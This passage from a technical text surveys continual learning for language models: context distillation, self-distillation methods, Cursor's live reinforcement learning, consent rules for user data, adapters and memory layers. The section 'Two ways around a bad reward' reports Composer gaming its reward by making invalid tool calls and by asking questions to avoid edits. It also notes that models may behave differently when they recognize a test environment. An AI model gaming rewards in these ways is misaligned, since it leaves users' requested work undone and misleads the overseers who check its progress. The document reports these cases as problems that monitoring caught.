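Ordinary further training needs example answers or a score, and a day of real work often produces neither. A coding assistant's log may contain ten error messages and a programmer's complaint, but no worked solution to copy. The model can still often use such a record well when it is in the context. Context distillation, introduced earlier, uses this ability to train the record's lessons into the weights.

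### From a log to a weight update

For the assistant that kept forgetting to start the database, the procedure has four steps.

1. Software saves the assistant's attempts, including the commands it ran and the errors that came back.
2. A model reads the logs and writes down lessons that should apply to later work, such as "start the database before running the tests".
3. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a task together with these lessons.
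4. Another copy, the student, receives the same task without the lessons. Training adjusts the student's weights until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

The procedure needs no reward, but the teacher has to do better with the lessons than without them. If the lessons are wrong, the student learns the mistakes too.

### Two ways to match the teacher

Engineers have to choose who writes the training text and in which direction to measure the KL divergence. The two usual combinations are:

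off-policy loss = average, over text the teacher wrote, of the sum over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

on-policy loss = average, over text the student wrote, of the sum over tokens of KL(student ‖ teacher)

KL(teacher ‖ student) is the forward KL, the divergence from the teacher to the student, and KL(student ‖ teacher) is the reverse KL. Suppose the next token must be "database" or "server". The teacher has read the note and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the student gives 0.3 and 0.7. Then:

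forward KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53

reverse KL = 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to an answer the teacher is likely to produce, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for favouring answers that are unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher divides its probability equally between two good answers and the student gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the forward KL is 1.27 and the reverse KL is only 0.60.

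Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text has a separate effect. Text written by the teacher shows a good attempt from start to finish, but the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When the student writes the text, it gets corrections where it goes wrong, though the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote, even if it is poor.

### Learning the rules of two small games

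In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues ran the whole cycle at Microsoft Research on two text-based games, Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a 3 by 3 grid with two holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to infer them from feedback, such as being told it had hit a wall. The first paper in the series, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), also drew lessons from a model's attempts at mathematics problems, without an answer key.

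In the games, the model read its logs one by one and added new lessons to a growing list. It repeated this with different random seeds to produce ten lists. During training, the student saw the opening of a saved game and wrote only the next move, while a frozen copy of the model, given one of the lists, supplied the target probabilities. The training software therefore never had to run the game. A developer who has a customer's logs but no access to the customer's systems is in a similar position. The updated model then played new games, and the cycle repeated.

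Extracting lessons from the logs was essential. In the first round of Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights solved 7.5% of new puzzles unaided. It solved 10.9% with raw logs in its context, but only 7.8% after distilling those logs into its weights. With extracted lessons in its context it solved 18.2%, and after distilling them it solved 21.4%. The distilled model can outperform the model with the lessons in its context because it trains on many game positions that did not contribute to the lessons.

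The lessons also had to suit the model learning from them. A model with 1.7 billion weights reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake after distilling its own lessons, but only 22.7% with lessons from a model more than twice its size. Success rates rose over successive rounds, and on-policy training did better than off-policy training while largely preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. Each run used a single game, so the experiment did not test whether learning a new subject would damage knowledge of an earlier one.

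### Demonstrations and error messages

The teacher can also receive help with the specific question the student is answering. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher receives an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student writes an answer without access to the expert's, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The method's theory uses reverse KL, but the team found that forward KL, still computed on text the student wrote, worked better in practice.

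They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of examples without a demonstration and all of them with one in its context. The model with the demonstration, which served as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with ordinary SFT. They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT, the model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, whereas with SFT it lost each skill once training moved to the next. Distilling from answers the teacher had written in advance worked better than SFT but not as well as SDFT's on-policy training.

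SDFT also taught the model new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT and 91% for the original model with the right article in its context. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the model scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

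SDFT took about four times as long as SFT, and it depends on the model's ability to learn well from its context. On the science task, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion weights and 7 points higher with 14 billion. Some student models also copied the teacher's phrasing and began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly fixed this.

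Expert answers are scarce in everyday work, but error messages are plentiful. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which shows the teacher the feedback on the student's attempt and, if another attempt at the same question succeeded, that solution as well. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and gives a probability for each token in light of the feedback, which provides an advantage for every token:

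advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the database example, this is +0.98 for "database" and −1.25 for "server". GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn from error messages when every attempt fails.

On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Training used half of the tests for each problem and evaluation used all of them, so part of the gain may reflect practice on these problems. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. SFT on the teacher's successful answers scored lower than SDPO on both, with 42.7% on the programming problems and 41.4% on the unrelated benchmarks.

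Hübotter and colleagues found that the teacher had to change more slowly than the student. When the teacher used the student's latest weights at every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and two kinds of slowly updated teacher reached about 50%. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, probably because a weak model makes poor use of feedback.

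Feedback doesn't always help a stronger model either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to writing fast programs for graphics chips. Models trained with compiler errors and timings in the teacher's context scored 26.3%, compared with 30.4% for models trained without them. Results with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% across three runs, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback helped, and it is only weak evidence that feedback hurt.

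### Fifty changes to one model

CORTEX, which Zhang and colleagues developed alongside the two ratios described earlier, trains on the teacher's text. The model reads a context, writes questions that the context might help answer, and answers them with the context in view. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities and internal states on these fixed answers. Training changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold many of a model's factual associations. One version adds low-rank adapters to these layers, and the other adds a few new units.

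The hardest test was a sequence of 50 factual changes to a model with 14 billion weights. At the end, the version with new units recovered 88.9% of the benefit the contexts had provided and kept 99.8% of the model's performance on unrelated tests. The best of five specialised fact-editing methods recovered 28.5%. But in the previous section's twenty-fact experiment, distillation retained less than fine-tuning on varied examples.

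Much of CORTEX's success depended on replay, in which the software kept the old questions and had the current model answer them again before each update. With replay, accuracy on the first 25 facts stayed above 96% after 25 later changes. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% with new units and 8.0% with adapters, even though the earlier additions stayed frozen. The model also couldn't always use the facts it had learned. After all 50 changes, the version with new units answered 95.3% of direct questions correctly but only 49.4% of questions that required combining the new fact with other knowledge.

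The results for practical experience were less consistent. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a Qwen model gained more from consolidation than from having the lessons in its context, but lost about 12% of its performance on unrelated tests. In a simulation of customer service, a different model completed 60.3% of tasks without lessons and 64.7% with them in its context. After CORTEX, it completed 62.0% with new units but 56.3% with adapters, which was worse than before. People prepared the contexts for these tests and adapted them to particular models where necessary, which makes the task easier than learning from raw logs.

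### When repeated rounds undo the gains

An assistant that learns from its work would have to write new lessons after each update and learn from those. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three such rounds with models that search the web, read pages and run code to answer research questions. DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, wrote the lessons in most of the experiments. Common ways of distilling the lessons into the weights improved performance in the first round and then made it worse.

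General lessons helped for longer than specific ones. Specific lessons recorded what had worked on a particular question. In a sample of them, 74% named a website and 94% contained names or phrases from that question. General lessons described strategies, such as how to plan a search or recognise a dead end. Both kinds helped at first, but after further rounds of on-policy training, the models trained on specific lessons performed worse than the original model.

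The timing of the lessons also mattered. With global injection, the teacher had the whole list in its context throughout a task, while with step-wise injection, another model selected the lessons relevant to each step. Advice on when to stop searching is useful near the end of a task, but at the start it can encourage the teacher to answer too soon. After three rounds of global injection, the student answered without using any tool in 63.82% of cases, which never happened with step-wise injection.

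The table shows accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding answers on websites, for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that initially scored 16.6%. All of these runs used general lessons, and the students answered without them.

| Who wrote the lessons | Injection | Who wrote the training text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Global | Student | 29.0% | 22.5% | 19.9% |
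| DeepSeek-V4 | Global | Teacher | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step-wise | Student | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step-wise | Teacher | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| The Qwen model | Global | Teacher | 21.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| The Qwen model | Step-wise | Teacher | 29.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |

Global injection led to the worst declines, including two on the teacher's text that left scores below the original model's. With step-wise injection, the on-policy score fell by 3.5 points over the three rounds but still ended at nearly twice the original model's. The gap between the two kinds of text was wider on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, where step-wise scores fell from 28.8% to 25.6% on the student's text and rose from 29.8% to 33.3% on the teacher's.

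The collapse passed from one round to the next through the teacher. After the second round, the model in the fifth row scored 18.7% without its lessons but only 9.0% with them in its context. The model with those lessons in its context was the teacher for the third round, and its student scored 8.5%. With step-wise injection, the lessons still helped after the second round, raising the score from 28.5% to 31.3%, so the next student had a better teacher to imitate.

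Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of on-policy training to the teacher having to work from states the student has already reached. Once the student has searched poorly, the teacher can suggest a better next step but cannot show what a good search would have looked like from the beginning. After one on-policy update, the student took an average of 21.9 turns per task, compared with 2.5 for the original model and 4.5 for the teacher.

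However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the text. Off-policy training used only the teacher's successful attempts, so it had information about success that on-policy training lacked. The paper's main text attributes those attempts to the student model with the lessons in its context, but the appendix attributes them to DeepSeek-V4. If the appendix is right, the off-policy students also learned from a much stronger model. In the global runs, each teacher's score closely matched the next student's, which fits the main text better.

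### Four subjects in a row

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) object to self-distillation itself, even on the student's own text. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or SDPO. In one version of SDPO the teacher's weights stayed fixed, and in another they moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step. The table shows the average score on ten tests covering these subjects as well as logic and general knowledge.

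| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, fast-moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subjects | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | 0.1% |
| Coding | 69.9% | 52.6% | 0.0% |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster at first, raising the score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the training sequence, SDPO's score had fallen to 34.4% and GRPO's had risen to 57.3%. Forgetting alone does not explain SDPO's decline, because training with SDPO on tool use lowered even the tool-use score.

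The fast-moving teacher failed more visibly. Mathematics and science answers had to end with a formatting command that puts a box around the result, but tool-use answers did not. During training on tool use, the model began to repeat the command endlessly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student produces the command, the teacher picks it up from the student, and the next update makes the command even more likely. When coding followed science instead, most scores held up through the third stage, but the tool-use scores fell almost to zero.

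Their theoretical argument builds on the finding, discussed earlier, that reinforcement learning tends towards the successful solution closest to the original model. For a fixed success rate, let the closest policy be the one that reaches that rate with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Wang and colleagues prove that:

KL(teacher ‖ original) − KL(closest ‖ original) = KL(teacher ‖ closest)

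The right-hand side is never negative, so a student that matches the teacher moves at least as far as necessary and usually further. In the earlier example with two correct wordings, reinforcement learning ideally moved their probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.92. A teacher that has just read a solution in the second wording might give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a divergence of 1.58. The extra 0.67 (calculated before rounding) takes the student further from its old behaviour without making it more accurate. The proof does not directly cover forgetting, so the team has to assume that a larger divergence causes more of it.

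### Why the results disagree

Task length probably explains part of the disagreement over whether to train on the student's text or the teacher's. SDFT and SDPO did well with the student's own text when each task needed a single answer, and Dong and colleagues limited their games to five turns. A web search can go wrong early and continue for twenty turns, which leaves the teacher much more to repair. The filter for successful attempts is a less convincing explanation, because Hübotter and colleagues also filtered the teacher's answers and on-policy training still did better. But length cannot be the only factor. On questions about unfamiliar software packages, CORTEX recovered 66% to 74% of the context's benefit using the teacher's text, while on-policy context distillation recovered 41%. The two methods also differ in several other ways, including the layers they train and the use of internal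 states.

The number and variety of rounds matter too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, SDPO with a frozen teacher matched GRPO after two subjects, so a shorter study would have missed the decline. Dong and colleagues repeated one game, so habits learned in one round were likely to stay useful in the next. Chen and colleagues tested only web research, so their most stable recipe has passed only the first half of the absorption test. SDFT, however, preserved earlier skills across three different subjects, which shows that changing subjects does not always make self-distillation fail.

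The teachers in these experiments also had different information. An SDFT teacher reads an expert's answer to the question, while an SDPO teacher may read only an earlier answer from the student, including any odd habits in it. Teachers that change quickly pass such habits back to the student sooner. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone and compared a teacher that moved 5% toward the student at every step with one that moved about 40% every ten steps, which is roughly the same overall speed. The average score over five tests was 65.3% with the teacher that moved at every step and 71.8% with the one that moved every ten steps.

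Finally, *Denser ≠ Better* gave SDPO a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, following Hübotter and colleagues, and four times as many questions per update. Both differences could have moved the SDPO models further from their starting point, regardless of how good the teacher was. In a second model from the same family, SDPO with a frozen teacher cut the average score from 51.6% to 34.9% after training on mathematics alone, while GRPO raised it to 53.6%. Because this drop came after the first subject, it cannot have built up over several subjects, and an unsuitable learning rate is a plausible part of the explanation. Separating the effect of the method from that of its settings would require tuning both methods for the whole sequence of subjects.

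## Training on real use after release

Most of the experiments described so far used games, test questions or invented facts. A product with many users generates experience from real work. When a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, deletes half of it and types "no, use the other library", the log contains a task, an attempt and a reaction. To train a model on such interactions, a developer has to record them, turn the reactions into rewards, update the weights, check that the new version is no worse than the old one, and release it.

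### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The best-documented example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. It first trained on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, then:

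expected reward for showing it = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. After training with a more elaborate version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but dismissed fewer bad ones.

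Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor's servers convert billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. Before release, the new checkpoint must show no significant regressions on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day.

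Sending all of a large model's weights this often would be slow, but each update changes them only slightly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated coding sessions, describes sending only the compressed differences between versions, which come to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Live training increased the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response delays by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The persistence figure is also hard to interpret alone, because a model can raise it by attempting only easy edits.

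These gains look like refinements of abilities the model acquired elsewhere. For Composer 2, further pre-training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions raised accuracy on CursorBench from 36.0% to 61.3%. Cursor has published no gain of that size from live use, though the two sets of measurements are not directly comparable.

### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor releases checkpoints so often because its training method needs on-policy data. The basic policy-gradient formula uses the current model's own actions to estimate how to improve it. Suppose an old checkpoint made a certain kind of bad edit in half of its answers, and an update reduced this to 5%. Training on the old checkpoint's logs would keep discouraging that edit as if it were still common, which could make the model avoid similar edits that are good. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy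 training makes such over-correction more likely.

The rewards are also noisy, because a user may delete a good edit when plans change or keep a bad one without reading it. In simulated training, software can compare several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, but a real user's request usually produces only one attempt.

Large batches help because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose users keep 70% of a model's edits. In a sample of 1,000 edits, the standard error of the measured share is about 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to detect an improvement of half a point. With a million edits, it is about 0.05 points. A company that wants both short cycles and large batches therefore needs heavy traffic. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, or at least 25 million per 1.5-to-2-hour cycle.

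Longer tasks will slow this down. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but users may check on a background agent only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a finished result. It will be harder to tell from this feedback which step went wrong. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, partly addresses this problem by training with a form of context distillation. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of a mistake and uses the model with the hint as the teacher.

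### Two ways around a bad reward

Reward hacking means earning a better reward without doing the task better. Composer's live training produced two cases. In the first, Cursor initially discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward for failing a task by making an invalid call. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

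In the second case, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Such questions are sometimes useful, but the reward continued to favour them no matter how rarely the model edited, and the editing rate fell. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

The simplified reward for Tab also gives zero for doing nothing. This works for Tab because it makes suggestions without being asked. A programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants one, so the same rule can reward the model for not making the requested change.

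Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, but real users complain when the work doesn't get done, so each attempt at cheating becomes a kind of bug report. Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognize an artificial environment and try tricks there that they would not use in production. Training on live use avoids this problem.

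But Composer's two cases show that the reward does not automatically reflect users' frustration. Cursor's software discarded the broken tool calls, and with them any information about how users reacted. In the case of the questions, the reward had no adequate penalty for leaving work undone, and only monitoring exposed the problem. Monitoring can also expose problems in simulations. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor's staff noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring tools also exposed reward hacking in Composer 2.5's training on synthetic tasks.

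Users also can't report faults they don't notice. If a programmer keeps an edit with a hidden security flaw, it still counts as an edit that persisted. Real users are a useful additional check, but the model's developer still needs tests and monitoring that don't depend on the reward.

### Learning behind a chat interface

Few companies have as much traffic as Cursor. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026), tested whether an agent could learn from far fewer interactions. The agent's software sends requests to an ordinary chat interface. Behind it, the system stores each attempt with its reward, trains a LoRA adapter and loads the new version while the agent keeps working.

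To learn from little data, CLaaS uses each attempt many times. It keeps recent attempts in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. This makes the data partly off-policy, so the system weights an attempt using the ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that made the attempt

If an answer's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5. The system also limits an attempt's influence once the ratio is far from 1.

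The team tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The model had to follow several rules at once while a second model adapted its messages to try to make it break them. A program checked the answers and supplied the rewards. The comparison system kept the weights fixed and put feedback from earlier scenarios into the context. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods that use only the pass-or-fail reward, while SDPO, the self-distillation method from the previous section, also uses written feedback.

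| Method | Success on groups not yet trained on | Forgetting, in points | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Forgetting here is the average drop from a group's best score to its final score. The first column is the best evidence of absorption, because the final scores include scenarios the model had practised. SDPO more than doubled the success rate on new scenarios, but the team did not test unrelated abilities, so it is unclear whether they got worse.

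The comparison probably understates what a model can do with its context, because the system stored up to 20,000 tokens of raw feedback and dropped the oldest entries first. In Dong and colleagues' games, extracted lessons helped much more than raw logs. Still, training on the same kind of feedback clearly worked better here than storing it.

With SDPO, reusing old attempts raised final success from 45.3% when they expired after one update to 75.2% when they lasted for 50. With REINFORCE++, final success rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when attempts lasted for 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. Cursor's insistence on fresh data therefore applies less to some methods than to others. CLaaS also had much more reliable rewards than a product could get from an ordinary user's next message, because a program checked fixed rules.

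### Whose conversations a developer may use

A developer also needs permission to train on what users write. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans with the user's permission. The company keeps this data for five years, compared with 30 days for users who refuse. The change excludes services under its commercial terms, such as Claude for Work and the API. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that consumers still had this choice as of July 2026.

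How freely users choose whether their conversations are used for training depends partly on the default setting. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic previously trained on conversations only if users opted in, but now does so unless they opt out. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an analysis of the consumer terms, finds that even if a user has opted out, Anthropic may still train on conversations that the user has rated or that its safety systems have flagged.

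GitHub likewise trains on individual subscribers' interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out, and excludes its Business and Enterprise plans. The data can include code from a private repository if the user works on it with Copilot. Cursor's policy depends mainly on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customers' data when the setting is on, but may use their code, prompts and editor actions when it is off.

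Business contracts can be stricter. Cognition's *Windsurf Data Use Guidelines*, for another coding product, prohibit training on customer data and require its deletion once the model has produced its output. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, lets employers consent on behalf of their staff. Permission to store data does not imply permission to train on it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days* reports that Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models as a record in case of misuse, even for business customers with zero-retention arrangements. According to the article, Anthropic says it will not train new models on these prompts.

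A company that holds user data can also be sold. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, published in October, reports that engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched an AI agent that Cursor was helping to build. The investigation shows why a customer might care who can use its logs, as well as whether the original supplier trains on them. An investigation alone does not establish that confidential data reached SpaceX.

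Even with permission, most developers are slow to use this experience. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers gave users a new model only every few months. Anthropic tells users that their data will help future Claude models, so anything learned from today's chat will appear in a later release at the earliest. Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted conversations, but deleting a chat cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

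### One model for everyone or one for each organisation

Cursor's live training updates one shared model. It pools evidence from many users and can teach the model skills that help all of them, such as a better way to search code. Shared training is a poor way to teach the model that one company's tests need a certain database, because that fact is useless to almost everyone else, barely affects the average reward, and may be something the company doesn't want in a model other customers use. A few malicious users could also poison the training data and affect the model for everyone.

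The consent rules make this problem worse. Business plans often exclude customers' data from training, so a shared model may learn least from the organisations with the most specialised work. GitHub partly compensates by training on data from Microsoft employees, which it says has increased acceptance rates in several programming languages, but the habits of one large company's employees don't represent those of all users.

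The alternative is a separate update for each organisation, for instance a private adapter trained only on its own logs. Jackson and colleagues are exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but they report no results yet. The main obstacle is the small amount of data. A company with 200 programmers who each make 50 requests a day would produce 10,000 interactions daily, one for every 40,000 that Tab handled, and would need 100 days to collect a million. Private training therefore depends on learning more from each interaction, through clear rewards such as passing tests, reusing the same attempts, or written lessons distilled from the logs.

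Each private version also needs its own regression tests. Training can expose confidential data within a company too. File permissions can stop most employees from opening a payroll file, but they no longer protect its contents once training has put them into a shared adapter. *Learning on the Job* (2026) avoids updating weights altogether by keeping lessons from deployment in external stores. These stores remained useful when the researchers moved them between different models, so an organisation could keep its lessons when it changed models.

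## Adding learned modules

A learned module is a set of trained numbers that engineers can attach to a model, remove, copy and test separately. A private adapter for one organisation is an example. An adapter that has been merged into the model's weights no longer counts, and a file of notes doesn't count because it contains text.

Modules make forgetting reversible, because the original weights never change and detaching the module restores the old model exactly. While attached, a module can still spoil the model's answers to questions it wasn't trained for. An organisation with hundreds of modules also has to work out which ones to attach, whether they work together, and what to do with them when the developer replaces the model.

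### One adapter per task

The simplest arrangement is a library of LoRA adapters, one for each task, and a router that decides how much each adapter contributes. For an input x, a layer's output becomes:

output = W x + g₁ B₁ A₁ x + g₂ B₂ A₂ x + …

The router sets the numbers g₁, g₂ and so on. Setting one to 1 and the rest to 0 attaches a single adapter.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of adapting Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Each rank-8 adapter held 3.4 million weights, so a thousand of them would take up about half as much storage as the model. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of science, reading, common sense and programming.

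| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% |
| Separate adapters averaged into one | 66.1% |
| Arrow, a router | 70.7% |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9% |
| Adapter generated from a description of the test | 73.9% |
| Separate adapter trained for each test | 75.8% |

Only the adapters in the last row had trained on practice questions from these tests. Arrow's score comes from an earlier study with different adapters and training tasks, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Still, with Arrow the model scored below the original on three of nine tests, including one kind of programming, where its score fell from 37.2% to 28.7%. The adapter trained for a test of everyday physical reasoning even lowered accuracy on that test, from 72.8% to 69.9%, because it had overfitted to the practice questions.

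### Cartridges

Some modules replace a single long document. When a model reads a text, each layer computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that the model uses to look up earlier text when it processes later tokens. Together, these keys and values form the KV cache, the working data described earlier. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model and trains a much smaller cache to replace the document. A Cartridge with 2,048 trained positions uses as much memory as a text of 2,048 tokens, about a fiftieth of what a 100,000-token document needs.

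Training a Cartridge to predict the document's own text taught it to reproduce that text almost perfectly, but the model then answered other kinds of question badly. The team therefore developed self-study, in which software shows the model a chunk of the document and a general instruction, such as to ask for a summary. The model writes a question and then answers it. Context distillation then updates only the Cartridge's keys and values, with the chunk in the teacher's context and the Cartridge in the student's.

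On tests with long documents, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One Cartridge covered a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at once. With this Cartridge, the model translated about as well as it did after reading a 60,000-token selection prepared by hand. Training a Cartridge of this quality took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so the method is worthwhile only when users ask many questions about the same document.

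Eyuboglu and colleagues also put the same material into LoRA adapters and used MMLU to test whether the model's general knowledge suffered. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the score fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of up to 0.96 gigabytes, it fell only to 54.3%. This is plausibly because an adapter changes the computation for every token, whereas the model can give little attention weight to keys unrelated to the question.

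### Networks that generate adapters

Half an hour of training is too slow for an assistant that needs to use a document immediately. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce an adapter in a single pass. The Text-to-LoRA hypernetwork generates an adapter from a written description of a task. Its largest version has 55 million weights. During training, it generated adapters for 479 tasks, and its weights were adjusted to make Mistral more likely to produce the example answers when using those adapters.

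The team also tried training the hypernetwork to copy finished adapters. It reproduced nine of them without loss of accuracy, but hypernetworks trained this way did not generalize to new tasks. Similar tasks can have adapters with very different weights, so copying adapters is a poor way to learn what the tasks have in common. A task description contains little experience, and the gain on new tasks comes mostly from the 479 training tasks. A hypernetwork cannot supply a company's private rules unless the description states them.

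In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead generate adapters from whole documents. Their hypernetwork has 309 million weights and produces a rank-8 adapter for about every 8,000 tokens. They trained it by context distillation on about 3.2 million passages. The teacher had each passage in its context, while the student had the adapter generated from that passage.

On 100 samples from a reading-comprehension test, the generated adapters recovered 86.6% of the score that a 2-billion-weight model achieved with the passage in its context. Generating each adapter took about a tenth of a second. Ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions per passage took more than ten minutes and recovered 65.0%, though Charakorn and colleagues expect it to overtake the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions. On longer documents, the adapters recovered about 86%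 of the full-context score on one benchmark but only about half on two others.

Later projects have generated adapters from code repositories and agent skills. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's adapter repeatedly as a supervisor comments on its work.

### Memory layers

A memory layer is a large table of slots, each with a trained key and a trained value. For every token, the layer finds the k slots whose keys match best and adds up their values, weighted by how well they match:

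output = s₁ v₁ + s₂ v₂ + … + sₖ vₖ

The match scores s₁ to sₖ sum to 1, and a further step adjusts the result to suit the input. Because each token uses only a few slots, an update can change those slots without changing the others. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its 22 feed-forward layers with a table of a million slots, whose values contain about a billion numbers.

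Updating every slot that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, since some of those slots also help with grammar and other general matters. The team therefore ranked the slots for each batch of training text:

score = share of the batch's reads × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

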